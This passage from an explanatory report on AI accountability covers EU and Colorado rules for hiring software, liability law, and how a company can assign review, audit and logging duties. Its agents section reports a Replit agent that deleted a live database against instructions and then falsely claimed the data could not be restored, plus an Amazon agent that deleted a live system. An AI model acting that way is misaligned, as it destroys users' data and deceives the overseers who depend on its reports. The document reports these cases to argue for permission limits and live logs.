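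After her rejection, Ruth can ask for an explanation under Article 86. The company must describe the program's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right, unlike the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, applies even if a person took part in the decision, and that the deployer owes the explanation. The developer's job is to supply the information the deployer needs. Ruth might learn that her short jobs lowered her score, but Article 86 does not entitle her to a new decision.

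The EU AI Act does not require an independent check of the hiring program before Ruth applies. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently need an outside assessment, so the developer certifies its own compliance, an arrangement Noel Sharkey distrusts. If an equality body takes up Ruth's complaint, it can request the compliance documents, which Ruth could not get herself, from the authority that enforces the Act. That authority must obtain them from the developer or the deployer if necessary.

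Annex III of the EU AI Act does not list motor insurance, and the Omnibus did not change the annex, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms. Summaries of the Act can mislead drivers on this point. For example, the introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* says deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights when they use high-risk systems to evaluate an "insurance price", but the annex limits this to life and health insurance.

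The neighbour can still rely on EU law against race and sex discrimination in services, and on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions if she can show that the price affects her significantly. The Omnibus could also help her, because it lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct unlawful discrimination, even in systems that are not high-risk. A car insurer could use such data to check whether postcode was acting as a proxy for ethnicity, but the Omnibus expressly creates no obligation to do so.

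| | Patient | Job applicant | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the Act treats the system as high-risk | It is a medical device (Annex I) | It screens candidates (Annex III) | It does not |
| Who checks it before sale | An independent body | The developer | Nobody, under this Act |
| Right to be told about the system | No | Yes | No |
| Right to an explanation | No | Yes | No |
| Start of the high-risk duties | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 | None |

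### What the delay leaves out

The duties for recruitment software were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the National Law Review describes their postponement as the Omnibus's most significant change. In the preamble, the European Union explains that the technical standards meant to show developers how to comply were late, as were many of the national authorities meant to supervise them. Without those standards, developers would have had no settled way to meet the duties on the original date.

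The treatment of software already on sale is harder to justify. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new dates is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, and its developer may keep selling new copies of the same model. The program that rejected Ruth could therefore be sold to another dozen retailers in 2029 without a risk assessment. The exemption may also discourage repairs, because a developer that redesigned the program to stop it penalising carers could become subject to the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

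The Omnibus postponed the articles that define and regulate high-risk systems, but not Article 86, the right to an explanation, which is in another chapter and formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. However, Article 86 refers to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for existing software also covers the whole Act except the bans on certain practices, so Ruth would probably fail if she invoked Article 86 today.

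### Who pays when something goes wrong

In *A ‘Human-Centric and Lifecycle Approach’ to Legal Responsibility for AI*, Ozlem Ulgen, a lawyer at Birmingham City University, separates "prospective" duties, which aim to prevent harm, from "historic" responsibility for harm that has already happened. Ulgen argues that people should carry both from design to deployment. The AI Act is almost entirely prospective. A regulator can fine a developer or deployer that breaks it, but the Act gives an injured person no right to compensation.

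The EU's new Product Liability Directive provides part of that right. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product can claim against the manufacturer without proving carelessness. If the sepsis program recommends a dangerous dose, the doctor gives it and Ruth's father suffers kidney damage, her father has to show that the program was defective, that he was injured and that the defect caused the injury.

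A patient would usually struggle to prove a defect in a program he can't examine, so the directive helps him in three ways:

- If he presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose what it knows, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctions in normal use. A missing log can count, which gives the AI Act's logging duty a second use.
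- If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, he need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. One bad recommendation does not establish a defect, because the test is the level of safety people are entitled to expect, and no doctor or program is right every time. But the developer cannot reduce what it owes the patient because the doctor accepted the advice. It must pay the patient in full and then try to recover a share from others under national law. This addresses the worry that clinicians will become liability sinks, although the patient can still sue the hospital or the doctor for negligence.

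The directive compensates death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover a lost job, a higher premium or discrimination in itself. Ruth and her neighbour would have to rely on other laws, such as national equality legislation or the GDPR's right to compensation.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped Ruth mainly by giving her access to evidence, which applicants usually lack. The Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims that require proof of fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the software's output. The Commission gave a job applicant facing discrimination as an example of someone who could benefit. The proposal created no new right to damages, so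 Ruth would still have needed a claim under national law. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

### Colorado's first law and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 law would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists risk management among the deployer's duties. Deployers would also have had to assess each high-risk system every year, tell people about the system, give reasons for an unfavourable decision, let people correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

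Colorado's legislature postponed the start of the state's AI Act from February to 30 June 2026. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a court hearing a federal lawsuit temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. A legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay this law too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

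Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) concludes that the 2024 law will never take effect. But the repeal begins only on 1 January 2027, so the old duties may have been technically in force for six months. This made little practical difference because, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes, the attorney general had said he would not enforce them.

The replacement law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the requirement for impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The remaining duties mostly concern information and review. If Ruth had applied for her job in Denver, the software that ranked her would be covered, since the statute expressly includes rankings that affect an outcome and are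 more than a trivial factor in it. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the company would have to describe the software's role in plain language. If she asked, it would also have to name the program, its version and its developer, and the kinds and sources of data used, as far as the developer had supplied these details.

Ruth could correct a wrong date in her employment history, but the law gives her no right to correct a score or a prediction. To challenge the 41, she would need a human review. The statute defines this review well, requiring a reviewer who has training and authority, looks at the primary evidence and does not default to the software's output. This is much more than California's duty to corroborate a dismissal. Yet the company owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If 200 of the 592 rejected applicants asked for one, it could claim that the cost was too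 high. The statute does not say what cost is reasonable and leaves the attorney general to clarify the duty in rules due by 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act (Annex III uses) | Colorado, 2024 law | Colorado, 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must look for bias in advance | The developer | The developer and the deployer | Neither |
| What a rejected applicant learns | The software's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | The reasons for the decision | The software's role, within 30 days |
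| Whether she can get a new decision | No right under this Act | Appeal, to a human if technically feasible | Human review, if commercially reasonable |
| Who enforces it | National authorities | The attorney general | The attorney general |

Colorado's 2026 law is clearer than the AI Act about who is liable for discrimination. It states that a developer can be liable under the state's discrimination laws, a question Judge Lin had to decide by interpreting the word "agent". Courts must divide fault between developer and deployer, and the developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither can use a contract to pass the cost of its own discrimination to the other, so a powerful developer can't require its customers to cover that cost.

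Dividing fault can leave the applicant with less than the full award. Suppose a court awards Ruth $100,000 and finds the developer 70 per cent at fault. If the developer is bankrupt, she may collect only $30,000, because the statute does not make each defendant liable for the whole sum unless existing law already does.

Her father and neighbour would get little from the new duties. Hospitals and other organisations covered by the federal health privacy law are exempt from most of them, though the duties still apply to their employment decisions and they must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. Medical devices under federal oversight are exempt too. The law treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's separate insurance rules, which require them to test for unfair discrimination. From 2027, Colorado will require car insurers, but not employers,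 to look for bias in their software, while the EU will do roughly the opposite.

### The dispute over prevention

According to Byte Back (2026), industry critics objected to the broad scope of Colorado's 2024 law, its burden on companies adopting AI and the uncertainty about how to comply. The complaint about uncertainty is the strongest. A company that buys hiring software usually can't inspect the model, and the "reasonable care" standard doesn't specify how many tests to run or how large a difference between groups is acceptable. If every customer must assess the same product, they also pay to repeat work the developer could do once.

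The 2024 law partly met these objections. A company that carried out the listed duties was presumed to have taken reasonable care, and many deployers with fewer than 50 employees did not have to write impact assessments. Legislators then removed the assessment duty from both developers and employers. They could instead have published a standard test, or given the assessment to the developer and left the employer to check its own settings and results.

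Consumer groups judge such laws by how the decisions affect people. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy organisation EPIC, describes the 2024 law as covering access to jobs, health care, education, housing and "other life necessities". Unions add that workers rarely have any say in the systems that manage them. The European Trade Union Confederation considers the AI Act inadequate for regulating algorithms at work, so it has called for a separate directive.

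The best argument for a duty to look for discrimination is that its victims can't see it. An explanation or a review might correct a mistake about Ruth, but only the developer and the deployer have records of enough decisions to find a pattern affecting carers in general.

Enforcement of Colorado's new law also depends on someone noticing violations. Individuals cannot sue over a missing notice or a refused review, though they can still sue for discrimination. Only the attorney general can act, and he must normally first give the company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the financial year in which the law starts, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time. From January 2028, he must report each year how many actions he has brought and how many companies missed the deadline to fix a violation. The law does not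 require deployers to report how many people asked for a human review or how many decisions changed as a result.

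## How an organisation can build the chain

A right to human review, like the one in Colorado's new law, helps an applicant only if the employer has already decided who will review the decision, what they can see and how much time they get. An employer can settle these questions, and similar ones about testing and monitoring, before it buys any software.

### From purchase to appeal

Suppose the supermarket company that rejected Ruth Hallam is replacing its screening program. It receives 10,000 applications a week for about 17 vacancies like the one she applied for. For each step, the company writes down who decides, what record that person keeps, who can question them and what happens if the step fails. The operations director is the named senior manager and answers to the board for the whole process.

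| Step | Who decides | Record | Who can question it | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Head of personnel | What the program should predict, and whom it could harm | Operations director | The company does not look for a supplier |
| 2. Agree the contract | Head of purchasing | Terms giving access to the developer's evidence | Operations director | The company buys from someone else |
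| 3. Test the program | Internal auditor | Results by group, and any faults | The board, the equality body | Nobody uses the program until the developer fixes it |
| 4. Set the cut-off and staffing | Head of personnel | Reasons for the cut-off, and minutes per application | Operations director, internal auditor | The company pays for more reviewers or stops using the program |
| 5. Decide on an application | Recruiter | The score, the program's version and her own reasons | Head of personnel, the applicant | Another recruiter decides again |
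| 6. Monitor results and updates | Internal auditor | Monthly results by group, and every change to the program | The board | The operations director suspends the program |
| 7. Hear an appeal | A reviewer from outside personnel | The applicant's account, and a reasoned reply | The applicant, then the equality body or a court | The company reconsiders her and looks for similar cases |

If Ruth appealed under this procedure, the reviewer would ask about her two short jobs and could send her application back for an interview. The auditor would then look for other applicants who lost points for the same reason, because most of them would not have complained.

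The early steps are hard to add later. In October 2026 Britain's FCA published examples of how financial firms use AI. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who would oversee them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to report them or challenge a decision, and the oversight added afterwards left gaps in accountability.

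### Contract terms that secure the evidence

The developer holds most of the evidence about a program, and a buyer has the most bargaining power before it pays. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, note that providers of AI services use standard-form contracts, at least for smaller customers. The supermarket company is large enough to ask for more:

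- the developer's test results for each group of applicants, and a description of the records the program learned from;
- permission to run its own tests, including tests with invented applications;
- the information needed to explain any score, within ten days of a request;
- notice of every change to the program, with the old version available for another 90 days;
- the names of the developer's own suppliers, and a promise to obtain evidence from them;
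- permission to show all of this to a regulator or court.

The contract should also let the developer look for problems, which Workday's contracts make difficult. The supermarket company could let its developer compare success rates by group without seeing anyone's name.

A shop with 20 employees has little chance of negotiating such terms. It might do better with a simple scoring formula that the owner can read. Even a large company gains little from a right to see test results if nobody on its staff can interpret them.

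### Auditing the program from inside

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes a five-stage audit that a company's own employees carry out before a system's launch. Each stage produces documents. Most of the paper's writers worked at Google.

1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the system is for, review its ethics and assess whom it could harm.
2. Mapping: they record who contributed what, interview the people building the system and begin a list of ways it could fail.
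3. Artifact collection: they gather the developers' documents, such as a datasheet on the training data and a "model card" on how well the model works for different groups.
4. Testing: they try to make the system fail, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's stated principles, agree repairs with the engineers and put everything in a "design history file", an idea borrowed from makers of medical devices.

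At the supermarket company, the mapping stage should identify the risk that the program marks down carers. The auditor could test for this with 200 pairs of applications that are identical except that one application in each pair includes two short jobs. If the short jobs lower the score by 15 points on average, the head of personnel has to decide whether that is acceptable. She should set the limit before she sees the result, or she may be tempted to accept whatever the program does. Raji and colleagues point out that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk. They suggest that similar limits could be developed for ethical risks, but they do not propose any figures.

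Internal auditors can inspect training data and early versions of a model, whereas outsiders can usually see only its outputs. But Raji and colleagues designed the audit for companies that build systems. The supermarket company can define the purpose and run tests itself, but it needs the developer's cooperation to get the datasheet and model card.

Internal auditors also share their employer's interests, and Raji and colleagues warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. The supermarket's auditor should therefore report to the board rather than to the head of personnel, who chose the program. This reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it, because the board also wants to fill vacancies cheaply.

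Raji and colleagues illustrate the audit with two invented projects, a tool that screens reports of child abuse and a photo booth that takes a picture when someone smiles. These examples show what an auditor would do, but not whether a company would give up a profitable product after a bad audit. The paper also draws on aviation, which has about one accident for every two million commercial flights. Manufacturers, airlines and regulators all contributed to that record, so it is weak evidence that internal audits work on their own.

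### Checking that each duty is possible

Even if a company assigns every duty, some staff may be unable to perform theirs. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, offer a way to check. They map an event by completing the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" for everyone involved. Besides cause, blame and liability, they consider "role-responsibility", the tasks and duties that come with a post. A duty should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the support available and not conflict with the person's other duties.

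The duty given to the recruiter who handled Ruth's vacancy failed most of these tests. "Check the ranking" did not specify what to check, one afternoon was too short, and the pressure to fill the post quickly discouraged her from reading further down the list. A better instruction would be to spend five minutes on each application before looking at its score, and then record a reason.

The map also breaks Ruth's rejection into separate events. The program gave her 41 points, the head of personnel allowed one afternoon for review, the recruiter stopped after 40 applications and the company's system sent the email. Software cannot have legal or moral duties, so the map has to link the score to the people who decided what the program would predict.

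Porter and colleagues demonstrate their method on an invented collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one. The example shows that the map can describe a complicated accident, which is useful to an investigator. It does not show that drawing a map beforehand makes accidents less likely.

### The cost of reading every application

Reading 10,000 applications a week for five minutes each takes about 833 hours. At 40 hours a week, that is the work of about 21 full-time reviewers, before allowing for breaks or holidays. If the company employs three, they can give each application 43 seconds. They could read the score and perhaps the applicant's latest job, but they could not find out why the applicant left it.

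If each reviewer costs £35,000 a year, 21 reviewers cost £735,000 and three cost £105,000. The difference of £630,000 is about £1.21 for each of the 520,000 applications received a year. A company that claims a person considers every application should be able to show that it spent this money.

Three reviewers could still do useful work by reading only some of the applications. If they spend five minutes on each, they can properly review 1,440 a week. The company might give them 400 rejections chosen at random and use the remaining time for appeals and applications that scored close to the cut-off. If 5 per cent of all rejections were wrong, the reviewers would expect to find about 20 mistakes in the random sample and could estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points.

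The drawback is that more than 8,500 applicants a week would get no individual review. The company would have to tell them that software made the decision, and sampling would be unlawful wherever the law requires a person to make every decision. Still, reviewers who examine a sample properly would find mistakes that they could miss in 10,000 hurried checks.

### A log that exposes changes

An appeal reviewer or a court also needs to know that nobody has rewritten the record since the decision. A tamper-evident log uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of text. Changing even one character of the text produces a different code. The computer calculates the code for each record, hᵢ, from the record itself, rᵢ, and the previous record's code:

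hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

H is the calculation, and the two bars mean that the computer joins the two pieces of text. Suppose Ruth's rejection is record 212 and somebody later changes her score from 41 to 61. The record no longer matches its code. If the person recalculates that code too, record 213 no longer matches its own code, which depended on the old one. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), removing a record breaks the chain in the same way.

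An administrator who controls the whole database could recalculate every code from 212 onwards. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, therefore lets the operator store the latest code somewhere the operator doesn't control. The supermarket company could email the code to an external auditor every evening. *Mandato* (2026), another design for agents, lets an auditor check that the log is complete and unaltered without trusting the company that runs the system.

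A permanent log may conflict with an applicant's right to have her data erased, a problem that *NovaFabric* (2026) also tries to solve. In the *aiAuthZ* design, the operator can delete the personal details but keep the codes and the outcome, so the chain still passes its check. The company could then prove that it made a decision but could no longer explain it, so it should normally keep the details until the time for appeals and lawsuits has passed.

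The mathematics can show whether an entry was changed later, but not whether it was true when it was made. A recruiter can record "unsuitable" without opening the application, and the log will keep that entry unchanged. Planting test applications with known correct assessments among her cases would be a better way to catch her.

The survey of 100 practitioners in *Accountability Capture* suggests that this problem is real. Although 87 per cent of participants said their organisations kept automatic records, 23 said that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described people making mass changes to data to meet their performance targets, then reversing the changes after the audit. A tamper-evident log would expose both sets of changes if the software recorded every edit.

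Half of the participants said record-keeping had improved their organisation, for example in compliance or efficiency. Because these are participants' own impressions, they are modest evidence that records help and little evidence about whether decisions became fairer.

### A named senior manager

British financial regulation already requires firms to name responsible individuals. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a regulator approves people for the most senior posts before they start, firms certify each year that certain other staff are fit for their jobs, and almost all staff must follow basic rules of conduct (National Law Review, *SM&CR Phase 2*, 2026). Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The regulator can penalise a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

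The FCA applies this regime to AI instead of writing separate rules. It expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce the risks from AI in their areas, and to get expert help when they need it. This standard is demanding but fair, because a manager who asked the right questions and acted on the answers would not be at fault just because a program made a mistake.

In October 2026 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, proposed to relax the regime. They would abolish annual certification and let firms appoint some senior managers without prior approval. DLA Piper's *Senior Managers And Certification Regime Reform* (2026) reports that managers in those posts would keep the same personal duties. Appointments to the chief operations post would still need prior approval, partly because of the risks from advanced AI. National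 Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026) reports that the regulators also want to abolish two posts at firms that only the FCA regulates, because they think firms have used them as catch-alls.

The FCA's findings on AI show that naming a responsible manager is not enough. The regime that requires firms to name one has covered banks since 2016 and now covers most authorised firms, yet some still deployed AI without clear oversight. Nobody knows how those firms would have behaved without the regime, so the findings do not show that it has failed.

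The supermarket company is outside the regime, so no financial regulator can penalise its operations director. If the board wants her to face consequences, it has to write them into her contract, for example by making part of her bonus depend on whether reviewers had the time they needed.

### Suppliers the buyer cannot see

The supermarket's contract is only with the developer, which may have bought much of the program from others. The developer might rent a language model from a second company, which runs it on a third company's computers. Cobbe and colleagues argue that usually nobody controls such a supply chain as a whole, and that each participant may know little about companies even one or two steps away. Their example is exam-monitoring software that universities buy from one company but that relies on Amazon's face recognition. If the face recognition works badly for some groups,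 so does the monitoring software, and the university may notice only when students complain.

Every company in the chain can give a language model its own standing instructions, called system prompts. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each company can see only the prompts it wrote. The supermarket might tell the model to ignore gaps in employment without knowing that the developer's prompt favours "continuous experience". According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), researchers still have relatively little documentation of who supplies whom.

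Some lawyers respond to this kind of problem by proposing strict liability, as a review on the law site Jotwell notes. Strict liability would help Ruth get compensation, but it would not show the supermarket company which component to repair.

The company can make progress without a complete map. If each supplier has promised to obtain evidence from its own suppliers, they can pass a question about Ruth's score back one contract at a time, though the search would end at any supplier that had refused to make that promise. The company can also test the finished product with invented applications, which requires no knowledge of the components. This test is necessary even if every component has passed its own. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) describes how components that each pass a safety review can break the rules when software combines them.

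### Updates after approval

The auditor's approval applies only to the version she tested. Cobbe and colleagues explain that providers now revise software continually after release and often run it on their own computers, so a program can change without the customer installing anything. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA found some financial firms had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed.

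The supermarket company could keep 1,000 old applications as a fixed test and run them through the program every week. If an application gets a different score, the developer has probably changed something, whether or not it gave notice. Some programs give slightly different scores each time, so the auditor should first measure the normal variation by repeating the test on one version.

Suppose an update changes the recommendation for 40 of the 1,000 applicants. Twenty lose a recommendation for interview and 20 gain one, so the total stays the same. The auditor finds that 18 of the 20 who lost theirs had held several short jobs, which the total alone would not show. The company's contract lets it keep the old version for 90 days while the developer explains the change. Without that term, the company may have to accept the update or stop using the program for screening.

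### AI agents that act in many steps

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in steps, choosing tools and sometimes passing work to other agents. Suppose a recruiter asks an agent to prepare a shortlist. It passes the employment checks to a second agent, which consults an outside company's database and receives a wrong date for one applicant. A third agent then rejects that applicant, and the log may record only that the third agent sent the rejection.

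*Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a similar case and proposes a measure called attribution completeness, the share of actions whose full chain an investigator can recover. Small gaps add up, so if the software correctly records 98 per cent of hand-overs and its failures are independent, it will have a complete record for only about 90 per cent of tasks with five hand-overs (0.98⁵). *SARC* (2026) specifies that each record must show who requested the action, which agent planned it, and which agent carried it out, with what tool and on whose authority.

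Authority is the hardest of these to prove. *Mandato* would have people digitally sign a mandate stating what an agent may do, and check each action against it. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that existing systems can confirm that a user authorised one program to act for them, but that no protocol in use can prove which person authorised an action at the third or fourth hand-over. If the agents belong to different companies, their logs may also be in incompatible formats. The FCA plans to work on a framework for agents' identity and delegated authority in finance.

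*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "liability firebreaks", set points in a long chain where an agent must either take on full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. Software cannot pay compensation, so the first option works only if the company operating the agent accepts the liability by contract. The second needs people with time to answer. If agents stopped once for each of the supermarket's 10,000 applications and each answer took five minutes, the supermarket would need its 21 reviewers again.

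The company must also enforce any limit on what an agent can do. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes a 2025 incident on the coding platform Replit. Despite instructions not to touch a customer's live data, an agent deleted a database with records of more than 1,200 executives. It then produced a false statement that the customer could not restore the data. Medsker and Virmani conclude that companies should remove an agent's technical permission to take forbidden actions, and should log each action as it happens instead of relying on the agent's later explanation. At the supermarket company, that would mean only a recruiter's account could send a rejection.

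### The risk of a scapegoat

Critics of naming one person fear that that person will take the blame for everyone else. Porter and colleagues cite the self-driving Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment, but nobody else was held criminally liable, even though engineering failures were well documented. Medsker and Virmani see the same pattern in a 13-hour outage at Amazon in December 2025, after an AI agent deleted and rebuilt a live system. Amazon blamed "user error" because an engineer's permissions were too broad. That was a human mistake, but the company's staff had also made one by not extending its two-person approval rule to agents.

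The opposite worry is that when responsibility is shared, nobody is held responsible. *Computer Says No* (2021) draws on research that describes accountability for algorithms as a "networked account", in which many people each explain their own part. This accurately describes how organisations work, but Ruth could collect seven partial explanations and still find nobody who must put things right.

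The first objection applies most strongly to naming someone like the recruiter or the safety driver, who is close to the harm but controls little of what led to it. It applies less to naming the operations director if she can suspend the program, pay for more reviewers and end the contract. Without those powers, she too is a moral crumple zone. If she has them, she should answer for whether the chain works, and the others should answer for their own steps. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* similarly recommends dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

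The records from each step help the company tell these cases apart. If a recruiter wrongly rejected someone after 43 seconds because the company employed only three reviewers, the operations director has to explain why she approved that staffing. If the recruiter had five minutes and never opened the application, the recruiter has to explain that. If the developer concealed a bad test result, the company can pursue the developer. If the fault came from a combination of components that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, the operations director still has to make sure the applicant receives an explanation and a new decision.
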